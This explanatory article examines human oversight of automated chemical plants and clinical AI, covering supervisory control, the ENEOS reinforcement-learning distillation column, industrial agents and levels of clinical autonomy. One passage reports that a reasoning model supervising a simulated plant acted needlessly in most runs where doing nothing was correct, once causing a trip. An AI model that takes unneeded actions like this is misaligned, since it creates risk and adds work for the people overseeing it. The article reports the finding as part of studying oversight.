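# Setting objectives instead of running operations: human oversight in automated factories and hospitals

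## How operators became supervisors of automatic systems

Process automation uses machines to run physical processes that people once adjusted by hand, such as heating a chemical reactor or supplying oxygen to a patient. Early automation took over single movements, like opening a valve. Later systems took over the decisions behind those movements. In many factories and some hospital treatments, a person now sets an objective, such as a purity, an output rate or a blood-oxygen range, along with limits that the system may not cross. The system then handles execution, choosing the actions that serve the objective and carrying them out. People disagree about what the person should do in the meantime.

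### From the valve to the objective

The basic unit of automation is the control loop. In a tank of liquid heated by steam, for example, a thermometer measures the temperature, and a controller compares the reading with the set point, the temperature somebody has chosen. The controller then opens or closes the steam valve to reduce the difference. As the temperature changes, the thermometer takes a new reading and the cycle repeats. The valve is an actuator, a part that acts physically on the process. Engineers call this closed-loop control because the machine measures, compares and adjusts with no person in between. A household thermostat follows a simpler rule, switching the heating on below the set point and off above it.

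Industrial loops commonly use a finer rule, proportional–integral control:

valve opening = A × (gap) + B × (gap added up over time)

The gap is the set point minus the reading, and A and B are constants that an engineer tunes for the tank. Suppose the set point is 70 °C, the tank is at 66 °C and A is 5 per cent of the valve's travel per degree. The first term opens the valve by 20 per cent. On its own, that term would leave the tank slightly too cool permanently, because a tank that loses heat to the room always needs some steam, and the first term supplies steam only while there is a gap. The second term keeps growing until the gap has gone. The formula doesn't determine whether 70 °C is a sensible temperature, so a person or another machine has to choose the set point.

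*Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes the three layers of automatic control usually found in a chemical plant. The bottom, regulatory layer moves the valves within seconds to absorb fast disturbances. The middle layer brings the plant to its set points, usually by model predictive control, in which a program uses a mathematical model of the plant to forecast the effects of possible moves and picks the best one. The top layer chooses the set points on economic grounds every few hours or days. All three serve the aims of the engineer in charge, which *From Real-Time Optimization Techniques to an Autopilot for Steady-State Processes* (2021) lists as guaranteed product quality, compliance with safety rules and the law, and the highest profit over the plant's life. That paper uses "autopilot" to mean a system that would handle everything below those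 aims.

Automation has moved people from adjusting valves and other actuators to choosing set points and then, in some places, to setting objectives and limits, roughly in that order. The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have used as a test case since the early 1990s, illustrates these levels. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) uses a version in which controllers reset eleven valves and one stirrer every 36 seconds to follow nine adjustable set points. An automatic mechanism called an interlock halts the plant if the reactor passes 3,000 kilopascals or 175 °C. A person running this plant by hand would have to adjust the twelve actuators almost continuously, while a person working through set points would choose nine numbers, most of which can stay unchanged for hours. If a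 machine could manage seven of those, the person would set only the production rate and the product grade, which are close to what the plant's owner wants.

### The supervisor's five tasks

The standard name for the human role in the upper part of the stack, supervisory control, comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In supervisory control, a person plans, instructs, monitors and intervenes while a computer controls the process. Sheridan (1976), in *Toward a General Model of Supervisory Control*, described a person who divides attention among several displays and occasionally sends a new program to a computer, which stays in continuous direct control of the process. His examples included nuclear power stations, large chemical plants and industrial robots.

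The word "supervisory" is based on an analogy with office life. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of an American expert workshop, compared the operator to a manager who gives staff general directions, leaves them to work out the detailed actions, and receives summaries in return. A manager does not see everything the staff do, and the workshop concluded that the supervisor of a complex automatic system likewise cannot be aware of every event in it.

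Sheridan and Hennessy divided the job into five tasks, which the heated tank illustrates. The operator first plans, deciding that this batch of syrup needs two hours at 70 °C, and then instructs, or teaches, the computer by entering the temperature and time. While the batch cooks, the operator monitors it and perhaps lowers the set point by a degree if the syrup looks too dark. If the thermometer fails, the operator intervenes and closes the steam valve by hand. Afterwards the operator learns from the result and plans the next batch for 68 °C. Small corrections during monitoring can follow one another quickly, but a lesson from experience may take a long time to affect the next plan. Sheridan's essay *Automation* adds a sixth task, diagnosis, between monitoring and intervening. This is reasonable, since an operator who cannot tell what has gone wrong will struggle to choose a remedy.

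An override is an intervention that cancels or replaces an action the system has chosen. The 1984 report gives a simple case: a lift attendant sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button while the doors are closing automatically. Overrides in a power station are harder. In the nuclear plants that the workshop considered, electronics triggered the emergency safeguards in the most extreme conditions, so machines were not limited to the easy cases. Operators did the follow-up work and managed the less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

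The workshop also recorded the belief at the time that, for most complex processes, a human supervisor was far better than any computer at finding the best course in unusual circumstances. One reason was that nobody could define "best" numerically in such circumstances. This difficulty was part of the case for keeping a person in the upper part of the stack.

### Approval, exception and no routine check

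In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale was meant to counter the habit of describing systems as either automated or not. They were writing about remotely operated undersea vehicles, but the scale came to be used far beyond that field, and medicine later got a five-level scale of its own. Critics complained that the ten levels did not help designers choose among them, but Sheridan and Verplank had never intended the scale for that purpose.

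At level 1 of the automation scale, a person does the whole job. At level 10, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone. Most of the debate about oversight concerns the levels in between. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if a person approves. At level 6, it selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it. At level 7, it does the job and always reports afterwards, and at level 8 it reports only if someone asks.

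Three practical arrangements correspond roughly to parts of this scale:

- **Approval** (level 5). The system takes no action until a person has authorised that particular action, as when an infusion pump proposes a dose and waits for a nurse to confirm it.
- **Supervision by exception** (levels 6 and 7). The system acts by itself, and a person steps in after an alert or when something looks wrong.
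- **Operation without a routine human check** (level 8 and above). Nobody has the regular duty of watching individual actions, although people may examine the results later, in an audit or after an accident.

Approval and supervision by exception differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If a nurse is inattentive, a system that requires approval withholds the dose, while one supervised by exception gives it. Which is safer depends on whether acting or waiting is more dangerous.

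In practice, a single plant must use all three arrangements at once. The twelve actuators of the Tennessee Eastman process are reset every 36 seconds, which makes 1,200 settings an hour, too many for a person to approve one by one. The interlocks also act without human approval. Approval is feasible only at higher levels of control, where decisions are fewer and each has larger consequences, so disagreements about oversight mostly concern set points, procedures and treatments.

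### What AI changes

In conventional automation, an engineer writes the rule the system follows to reach a set point. With recent AI, a person can state the objective in ordinary language, and the system can learn or plan its own way of reaching it.

*Agent Manufacturing* (2026), a proposal for factories that AI agents coordinate, turns this into a definition. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools or machines. To qualify, the system must, among other things, accept goals in natural language without anyone first translating them into a fixed format. It must also break those goals into plans that reach further ahead than any pre-written control logic in the plant, and be able to use equipment and software as tools, including some that were not part of its training. A factory program with a chat window that matches each request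 to a list of pre-coded actions does not qualify, even if it converses fluently.

The learned route usually means reinforcement learning. Engineers still decide what counts as success by defining a reward, but they no longer write out the steps, because the system learns which actions earn the highest reward. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* describes how learned components can supply set points or control rules in place of the two upper layers of the plant hierarchy.

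Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, reviewed 88 publications on industrial agents built on large AI models, found in a September 2025 search. Three quarters described prototypes or early validation, and only eight reported systems in or near operation. The most common purpose was to assist a human user, which did not appear at all in an earlier survey of conventional industrial agents. Planning was the leading purpose in that earlier survey, at 36 per cent, but made up under 7 per cent in the 2026 review. Nearly all the publications date from 2024 and 2025, so they describe older models than those now available, but they suggest that engineers were bringing language models into factories more readily as advisers than as planners.

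Alhazmi's experiment went further and gave a reasoning model, a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, authority over the ordinary control loops of the simulated plant. In today's chemical plants, control-room operators hold that position and still handle most situations that the automatic layers cannot. At each new alarm, and otherwise every two hours, the model received a summary of the plant's state, named a likely fault and picked one action. It could move any of the nine set points within bounds, switch on ready-made control loops, run one of four audited procedures, order a shutdown or do nothing, but it could not operate valves directly. Software checked every proposal against fixed rules and, for proposals to move a set point or switch on a control loop, also simulated the next six hours.

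Across four configurations of the models, 153 of 156 simulated runs ended without an automatic trip. A conventional advanced controller, tuned for this plant, avoided a trip in all 39 of its runs and made more product, averaging 1,123 cubic metres against 999 to 1,058 for the models. In 40 of the 60 runs where the right course was to do nothing, the model acted anyway, once causing a trip that would not otherwise have happened. Each step in that run had passed the software check, but the sequence caused the trip. A human supervisor of such a system would therefore have to watch for needless actions as well as missed faults. Alhazmi had also given the simulator exact information about the plant's condition and the disturbance, which no real control room has.

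### A plant and a patient

Hospitals also use control loops. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, announced its *Draft Guidance* on the technology in 2021 and listed automated anaesthesia, mechanical ventilation, infusion pumps and dialysis among the possible uses. The engineering is similar to that of the heated tank, but as Lenz points out in *Keeping the Patient in the Loop*, the patient becomes part of the loop when the measured quantity is physiological. The machine takes over some of the clinician's work of responding to changes in the patient, which brings new kinds of risk.

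Processes differ greatly in what must happen when something fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) distinguished processes that can be shut down from those that must be stabilised. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. An aircraft cannot shut down in flight, so a person or an automatic system must keep it steady while the fault lasts. The time available also matters. If a process stays stable without intervention for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and then shut it down by hand. If a failure develops within seconds, it requires a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge concluded that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

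The process in the syrup tank can be stopped, but a patient's ventilation, like an aircraft's flight, has to continue. Designers of closed-loop medical devices therefore plan for a fallback mode, which RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, defines as the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops its normal operation. A ventilator in this mode must still deliver breaths, so it might hold a constant setting and call a clinician.

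The contrast has exceptions on both sides. As Alhazmi notes, an emergency shutdown of a chemical plant stops production and creates its own risks for equipment, and control engineers have worked on "safe parking", in which a disturbed plant moves to an intermediate safe condition and waits there. Some treatments, such as a dialysis session, can also pause for a while. The difference still matters for oversight because a system that needs approval to act waits by default, which is much better for a tank than for a patient who has stopped breathing.

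Patients also vary more than tanks of the same design. The same dose of an anaesthetic affects two people differently. The right target may differ too, so a set point that suits most patients on a ward can harm others. For example, clinicians often aim for a lower blood-oxygen range in patients with severe chronic lung disease, because too much oxygen can cause them to retain carbon dioxide.

Hospitals also differ from factories in needing the patient's consent. A factory owes safety to its workers and neighbours, and engineers can express much of that duty as limits on the process. A patient is both the process being controlled and the person it is controlled for, and an adult who is able to decide may refuse a treatment even if it would meet the clinician's target perfectly. The clinician therefore cannot set the objective alone. A patient under anaesthetic cannot object partway through,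 so except in emergencies the patient has to agree before the machine starts.

People hold four main views about what humans should do once a machine handles execution. Some engineers and clinicians want people to set objectives and limits, then intervene only in exceptional cases, because they think machines carry out the work better. Others want a person to authorise each consequential action before it happens. A third group would end routine human checks on certain tasks where they think checking adds delay or error but little safety. A fourth holds that people must keep doing part of the work themselves, because supervisors who stop practising it will eventually be unable to judge it or take it over.

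## The case for setting targets and leaving execution to machines

The case for handing execution to machines comes most often from process-control engineers and the operators who work with them. They complain that many otherwise automatic plants still have a few valves that somebody has to adjust several times an hour, day and night, because the installed controllers cannot cope with them. The work is tiring, and the results depend on who is on shift. A machine can make the adjustments more often and follows the same rule at any hour. On this view, people should spend the time saved on questions the machine cannot settle, such as how much steam a purer product is worth.

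Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, includes this division of labour in its definition of "industrial autonomy". When it announced a test at a chemical plant, the company described plants that respond with minimal human interaction, which frees operators for "higher-level optimization tasks" (Yokogawa, 2022). *Agent Manufacturing* argues that setting objectives, deciding how far to trust the machines and auditing the results should stay mainly human work, even if machines become able to do it, because somebody has to be accountable.

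Employers also have a staffing problem. Masataka Masutani, who managed production technology at the plant in the Yokogawa test, said the workforce was ageing and there were too few people to replace those who keep such plants safe. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, a Japanese synthetic rubber maker that was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. An AI has controlled one of the plant's distillation columns for more than four years, which has made it the standard example in the case for leaving execution to machines.

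### A column with two difficult valves

The column, in the city of Yokkaichi, purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Distillation separates liquids by boiling point. Heat drives the more volatile substances up the column as vapour, while the rest collects below. Butadiene and the hydrocarbons mixed with it boil at similar temperatures, so small disturbances can spoil the product. Operators have to keep the liquid in the column near a fixed level. They also have to balance steam, which takes fuel to produce, with waste heat from other processes, which is cheap but varies. A rain shower can upset the balance by cooling the column.

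Before the AI took over, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 trade-press article that Yokogawa sponsored. They had tried to automate the job and failed. The plant's basic controllers used the proportional–integral rule plus a third term that responds to how fast the gap between the measurement and its target is changing. Yokogawa's engineers say such controllers work poorly when several disturbances arrive together or the target changes often. The plant also had advanced process control, a model-based layer that feeds set points to the basic loops. Yokogawa says this layer works poorly with rapid vaporisation and large changes in the raw material.

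The replacement is a reinforcement-learning algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. According to a 2021 record of the project held by Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA), the system's sensor readings include the amount of feed entering the column, the temperature and the amount of material coming out. FKDPP uses these readings to calculate openings for the two valves. In its final form, it sets the openings directly, without passing set points to another controller.

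Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule that turns each set of readings into an action. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected total reward over time. The total matters in a distillation column because a valve movement that saves steam now may disturb the level several minutes later.

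At Yokkaichi the reward has to balance a steady level, product quality and the use of waste heat. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara institute, called the design of the reward the key to the method and recommended building process engineers' knowledge into it. Yokogawa's announcements do not give the formula, but a simple version might look like this:

reward = −A × (level error) − B × (steam used) − C × (impurity above the permitted amount)

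Suppose A is 2 for each percentage point of level error and B is 1 for each unit of steam. The system then gains by letting the level drift one point further from its target only if this saves more than two units of steam. If an engineer thinks this allows too much drift, they can raise A and train the system again.

### From simulator to direct control

The team built a simulator from the plant's design information so that FKDPP could learn there by trial and error. On the real column, its early mistakes could have ruined product or caused an accident. In Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, Yokogawa vice-president Kenji Hasegawa put the number of learning trials at about 30, a small number that Yokogawa lists among the algorithm's benefits. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues,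 2025), written by employees of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, argues that conventional reinforcement learning needs too many trials for process control, where each one carries risk and cost.

Engineers then tested the trained model against a year of real operating data to see whether it would have been stable and how it would have responded to problems. They repeated the test on live data and checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with the model's instructions. If the model's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, they trained it further.

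For the next six months, the AI only proposed valve settings. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system, the computer network they use to run the plant. This was approval, as described in the previous section, and the plant used it as a step toward supervision by exception. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said the long review reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model.

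Direct control began on 17 January 2022. ENEOS had required the column to run for at least 30 days entirely under the AI, and it ran for 35 days, or 840 hours, until a scheduled maintenance shutdown. Nobody took over manually, and every batch met its specification. In an undated customer interview, Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one manager recalled several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The moves turned out to be sound, and the staff now say they learn from them. But at the time, even experienced operators who knew the process well could not tell whether an unfamiliar move was clever or wrong.

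After the maintenance shutdown, the trial resumed and ran for almost a year. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system. The column had stayed stable while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C over the seasons. The company also reported that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were 40 per cent lower than under manual control. According to a footnote, the 40 per cent is measured against the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the plant's total steam use. Donepudi and colleagues present it as a saving for the whole column, but the column may also use steam that the figure doesn't cover.

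By 2026 the system had been in routine production for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, and Sakura reported no problems related to the model. Operators still staff the control room, where they monitor the column and can switch the AI off. Plant staff are also helping to refine the next model. The current one holds the level within about 5 per cent of its target, and they would like 2 per cent.

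### Which systems act and which advise

The same kind of software can control a process less directly than it does at Yokkaichi. Yokogawa describes three forms of its technology: one moves the valves, one enters set points for existing controllers, and one suggests set points to an operator. Only the third form leaves each change to a person. Companies often use "autonomous" loosely when they announce such systems, so it helps to ask which form they have installed.

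Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated FKDPP agents were directly controlling gas treatment at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant uses a liquid amine to remove hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, then heats the amine with steam so it can be reused. Engineers trained the agents on a simulator and introduced them in three phases, adding sections of the plant until the agents controlled the core of the unit. In early results, the process used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less electricity, but a detailed evaluation was still under way. Using several agents extends the method from two valves to a whole unit, but the agents' goals must not conflict.

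Honeywell, an American industrial group, has tested AI in a different role at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a system that makes recommendations and takes automated decisions, mainly to detect abnormal situations and deal with them before they develop. Honeywell's agents are meant to take over diagnosis and intervention, the parts of supervisory control that have depended most on experienced people, whereas FKDPP took over a repetitive adjustment. The evidence is also thinner than for FKDPP, because the installation was a live proof of concept and the companies reported only potential gains in efficiency and reliability. Honeywell's head of process automation nevertheless spoke of bringing autonomous control rooms "into production".

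Factory agents built on language models mostly give advice or handle logistics rather than control the production process itself. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) published a design for a "factory manager" agent that directs specialised agents. In its example, a camera on a circuit-board line flags a possible defect. One agent inspects the board again, another arranges for a robot to carry it to a repair station, and a third looks for the cause and writes a report recommending a fix. Whoever builds the system decides which of these steps an operator must review. At a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, agents built on the same design simulate how to fit a rush order into the schedule, taking into account costs, supplies and existing orders. NVIDIA puts the possible cost saving at "up to 20%", an upper limit rather than a measured average.

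Researchers surveying this field are cautious about giving such agents control of a process. In *Industrial Agentic AI*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged industrial use to be at an early stage and often reliant on predefined workflows. They sorted agents into five levels, from an assistant that looks things up to a system that improves itself, and found existing methods limited in process decision-making and control. One reason is that a language model can give different answers to the same question, and a wrong answer can damage equipment if it isn't checked before execution. Henkel and colleagues suggest that such unreliability may explain why so few of the agents in their review did planning. The 88 publications they reviewed also listed computing cost and slow responses among the most frequent limitations.

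The German company Evonik Oxeno has saved energy with an AI system that recommends efficient ways to run a plant, while operators make the decisions. The system, COMPAS, is used at plants in Marl and Antwerp that separate 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from similar hydrocarbons. Engineers simulated more than a million operating conditions and trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. In November 2026 Evonik reported that the first applications had cut steam use per unit of product by about 6 per cent and carbon dioxide emissions by over 8.8 per cent.

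The saving from COMPAS came from better advice about where to run the plant. Operators had been keeping a safety margin to protect quality, and the models showed how much of it they could give up. The 6 per cent saving cannot be compared with the 40 per cent at Yokkaichi because the two figures measure different uses of steam. The case for machine execution is strongest where the right setting changes too often for a person to keep up, as it did with the two valves. Advice alone may provide most of the benefit where a good setting lasts for hours.

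This technology is no longer unusual. In November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of CENTUM, its main control system, that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard (Yokogawa, 2026).

### Safety systems that the optimiser cannot overrule

Engineers who hold this view rarely ask anyone to trust the AI alone. Sakura said that at Yokkaichi "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The staff who told Yokogawa they weren't worried about the AI cited the plant's safety instruments as one reason.

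According to the FDMA's record, software first restricts the AI's output to a range that the equipment can safely take. A rule-based mechanism, with its own input from the plant, can then overwrite the output. Interlocks and alarms are separate from both, have their own input, and can stop the process whatever the AI has calculated. In the advisory stage, an operator also judged every setting. The plant dropped that step when it moved to direct control but kept the other barriers.

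The separate inputs matter when a sensor fails. Suppose the AI's level sensor sticks at a normal reading while the column fills up. The AI has no error to correct, so it leaves the valves alone, and a rule that relies on the same sensor will not help. An interlock with its own level switch can still close the feed valve, regardless of why the level is high or what the steam target is.

Adding a huge penalty for dangerous states to the reward does not guarantee safety, because training weighs that penalty against the rest of the reward and the system learns only from the situations its simulator produces. Some forms of reinforcement learning build limits into the training, but *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* calls hard constraints a major challenge in process control, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*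 (2025) finds that training with safety limits falls short of systematic assurance.

A second project in the FDMA's collection, by ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, addresses the gap between simulator and plant more directly. Its designers required the AI to report when the plant had moved outside the range of conditions in its training. They in effect acknowledged that this warning can fail by also setting a target for how rarely the AI should wrongly report that the plant was inside that range.

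Language models make separate safety systems even more necessary. Standards for safety controls, such as IEC 61508, assume that people can analyse the control logic exhaustively. *Agent Manufacturing* points out that nobody can do this for an agent that accepts open-ended instructions. One of the two remedies it considers is to confine the agent to higher-level decisions and keep a layer of simple, certifiable components beneath it. The Yokkaichi plant already has roughly this structure, although its AI is far simpler than a language model.

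This dependence on interlocks limits where the argument applies. An interlock protects only against dangers that somebody foresaw. It will not prevent an AI from wasting steam or wearing out a valve by moving it too often. It also needs a safe state to switch to. A distillation column has one once the heat and feed are off, but a patient's treatment often does not.

Switching off the AI is a separate safeguard from shutting down the column. ENEOS staff describe it as returning the control system to normal operation. For these two valves, normal operation meant a person adjusting them every 15 minutes, because the conventional controllers had never managed to control them. The fallback therefore relies on a skill that operators have had little reason to use since 2022, a weakness the company accounts don't mention.

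### What the company figures leave out

Almost all public information about these installations comes from firms that sell or use them, and the published figures are selective. The information is still worth considering, because ENEOS has kept the system running for four years, which a company would be unlikely to do if the controller regularly spoiled its product.

The published accounts include little information about interventions. For the 35-day test, Yokogawa reported that "basically, no human intervention was required", and Control Global's account mentions no manual takeover. For the four years since, no one has published how often operators switched the AI off, how often its output hit the rule-based limits or how many times an interlock acted. At Fadhili, Yokogawa reported a "significant decrease" in manual intervention but gave no number. Some interventions evidently remain, and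 a supervisor would want to know whether they are easy or difficult.

The public record also leaves out failures. Companies announce the projects that worked, so we cannot tell how many columns the method failed on or how many pilots ended without an announcement. Even at Yokkaichi, the accounts differ on what happened to the AI model after a maintenance shutdown. The 2023 announcement says that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown, and cites this as evidence of robustness. The customer interview says that a new version, "with even higher stability", started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both may be true if the old model would have worked and Yokogawa improved it anyway. But if the new model was needed, the system is less robust than the announcement implies, and the plant will depend on specialists whenever its equipment changes.

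The most important gap is the lack of a comparison with a good conventional controller. The 40 per cent saving is measured against operators turning valves by hand, and part of it may come simply from adjusting the valves more than four times an hour, which a good conventional controller would also do. ENEOS and Yokogawa reply that conventional control had already failed on this column, and Sakura advises other plants to leave conventional controllers alone where they work well. That answer is sensible for this column, but another plant still can't tell from it whether to buy an AI or a better conventional controller. Yokogawa also does not state what the Fadhili savings are measured against. In Alhazmi's simulated plant, a well-tuned conventional controller made more product than the language models and avoided every trip.

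Before-and-after figures are also hard to interpret because other things change in the meantime. Engineers modified the Yokkaichi plant during the trial period, and the supply of waste heat varies. A plant could get a much better estimate by alternating weekly between the AI and its best conventional controller, and publishing the steam used per tonne of product under each.

Hasegawa wrote that the old process had also made good product most of the time, apart from occasional brief upsets, and that quality during the 35 days under the AI matched average periods of normal operation. A month without a bad batch was therefore a good result but not an extraordinary one. The AI clearly changed only the energy bill and the operators' workload.

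The benefit to operators is the hardest part of the case to check. Donepudi and colleagues say that autonomous operation let control-room staff move towards higher-level supervision, but none of the accounts describes what they did with the time. The FDMA's record of the project also lists a possible reduction in the number of staff the plant deploys around the clock. Honeywell advertises that its system can widen each operator's responsibilities and let less experienced staff run a plant. If a company uses the saved time this way, fewer people watch more equipment, and they may have no more time to think about goals than when they were turning the valves.

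## The case for human approval of each consequential action

At Yokkaichi, operators approved the AI's valve settings for six months and then stopped approving them. Many clinicians and medical bodies think hospitals should keep human approval for any action that could seriously affect a patient. They accept software that gathers information, suggests treatments or fills in an order, as long as a named professional makes the final decision.

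One of their reasons is that patients differ in ways a general objective misses. A machine might be given the objective of keeping potassium in the narrow range the heart needs, usually about 3.5 to 5 millimoles per litre of blood. But Houston Methodist's *ICU/IMU Electrolyte Protocol with NORMAL Magnesium Replacement* (2026), a Texas hospital group's standing orders for replacing potassium and other electrolytes in adults in intensive and intermediate care, does not apply to every patient. Unless someone specifies otherwise, it excludes those with kidney failure, chronic heart failure, high blood pressure caused by pregnancy, or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid. Failing kidneys clear potassium slowly, so an ordinary dose can accumulate. Staff must also check every day that the orders still suit the patient.

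Supporters of human approval worry less about checks a machine could do than about facts missing from its records. A nurse may know that a blood sample came from an arm with a drip running, which can dilute the blood and make potassium look lower than it is. A patient may have told the doctor an hour ago that they want to stop treatment. This argument is weaker when the approving doctor works remotely and sees only the records the machine has already used.

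Some mistakes also cannot be undone. An operator can often send impure butadiene through the column again, but a large dose of potassium given too quickly can stop the heart within minutes. Patients also expect somebody to have considered their case and to be able to explain the decision. This expectation is partly moral, and it would remain even if the machine made fewer mistakes.

### One potassium order at five levels

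*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, proposed a five-level scale of clinical autonomy. Suppose an adult in intensive care has a potassium level that has fallen to 3.1. A typical response might be 20 millimoles of potassium through a drip over two hours.

| Level | What happens to the potassium order |
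|---|---|
| A0, informational support | The system displays the reading and marks it as low. The doctor works out what to do. |
| A1, advisory decision support | The system recommends 20 millimoles over two hours. The doctor decides whether to write an order. |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | The system prepares the complete order. Nothing happens until the doctor authorises it. |
| A3, bounded delegated action | The system issues the order itself if the patient meets conditions the hospital set in advance. |
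| A4, adaptive autonomous management | The system manages the patient's potassium for days, ordering tests, changing doses and revising its plan as the patient responds. |

The level applies to a particular task and action in a particular workflow, so one product can have several levels. It might be at A3 for potassium and A1 for antibiotics, or at A2 on one ward and A3 on another. The level depends on who has the authority to carry out the action and whether a person has authorised it for this patient. Liu and Liu also describe how strongly the system influences the decision, how far ahead it acts and how freely it can change its own scope.

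The doctor decides at both A1 and A2, but at A1 the doctor must write the order, whereas at A2 the system prepares it and the doctor can accept it with one click. Liu and Liu therefore require authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. If a doctor signs the potassium order without looking at the patient's kidney results, the authorisation is explicit and specific to the case but not informed.

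Hospitals already use software that prepares orders. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a 2026 guide, describes a tool from the American medical-records company Epic that can search clinical data by itself and fill in sets of orders. The guide also warns that most academic medical centres designed their rules for AI that only advises.

### When a person stops authorising each case

At A2, a doctor decides whether a particular patient should have a particular dose now. At A3, somebody has set a rule in advance, perhaps months earlier, for which patients should get which doses, and the system applies it without further approval.

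Hospitals already delegate this way to people. At Houston Methodist, the potassium protocol is a nursing order that can stay in force until someone discontinues it, so a doctor doesn't have to write a new order for every low reading. A3 differs because the rule can operate without a trained person applying it to the patient. A nurse may still hang the bag and notice a problem, but if the system sends the dose straight to a pump, that check is lost too.

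Suppose the patient's kidneys begin to fail at two in the morning, and the last blood test, from the previous day, was normal. Houston Methodist's definition of acute kidney failure includes urine output below 30 millilitres an hour, so an A3 system could detect the problem if someone has entered the night's urine measurements. If no one has, the patient still appears suitable in the record and the system gives the dose. A doctor asked to approve the dose might notice the missing measurements, or might approve it anyway.

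A doctor who misjudges one order at A2 harms one patient, whereas a bad rule at A3 affects every patient it covers until someone notices. But the hospital can correct a rule once for everybody, which it cannot do with the habits of 50 doctors. How much the wider harm favours approval depends on how quickly the hospital would discover a bad rule.

Liu and Liu do not rule out A3. They would have the hospital write an "automation scope of practice", a record of what the system may do and under what conditions, much as professional rules limit what a nurse or pharmacist may do. An "autonomy safety case" would then link that authority to evidence from where the system is used and list the remaining risks. For potassium, the record might limit the system to adults in intensive care who have had a blood test in the past few hours. If the laboratory data feed failed, the system would drop back to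 A2 or stop. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks. They also want independent tests of whether different assessors would assign the same level and how much work the controls would create.

Others draw a similar line. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* treats the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical transition. Utah has already let an AI system renew prescriptions, and in November 2026 its officials published a draft law that separates "assistive" systems from "directive" ones. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), an assistive system takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision", while a directive one acts before review, under an approved written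 protocol. The draft defines meaningful review as evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. A doctor who approved a whole night's potassium orders with one click would probably not meet that definition.

### What the American Medical Association wants

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors in the United States, holds this view more firmly than most bodies. In June 2026 its House of Delegates adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker". The policies apply to insurers' coverage decisions as well as treatment.

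The AMA's governance framework for agentic AI followed in October. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reported its principle that agents performing clinical functions must have evidence behind them and must keep performing well. The framework's four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does. The concern, Vaidya explains, is that an agent completing several steps unsupervised can cause serious harm before a clinician can intervene. Bruce (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, summed up the AMA's position as a demand that AI "earn clinical authority through evidence". Later that month, the AMA set out in more detail how the parties should share responsibility (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*).

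Requiring evidence is different from requiring approval. If an agent handled potassium better than doctors for several years, the October principle would seem to favour giving it more authority, while the June policy would still leave the decision with a doctor. The two are compatible for now because few agents could meet a serious standard of evidence. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026), a short review, found mostly technical tests, proofs of concept and conceptual frameworks, with relatively few prospective studies in routine care.

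Some doctors want a limit on AI that would stay in place even if the evidence for AI improved. A resolution submitted to the AMA in March 2026 called for model legislation declaring that AI will not serve as a "prescriptive or care management substitute for a physician". The AMA's own description of the doctor's job is more flexible. In its August 2026 framework, summarised in *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine*, the AMA tells doctors to apply their judgement and accountability "where they create the greatest value for patients". That could mean signing every order, or signing fewer and thinking harder about each.

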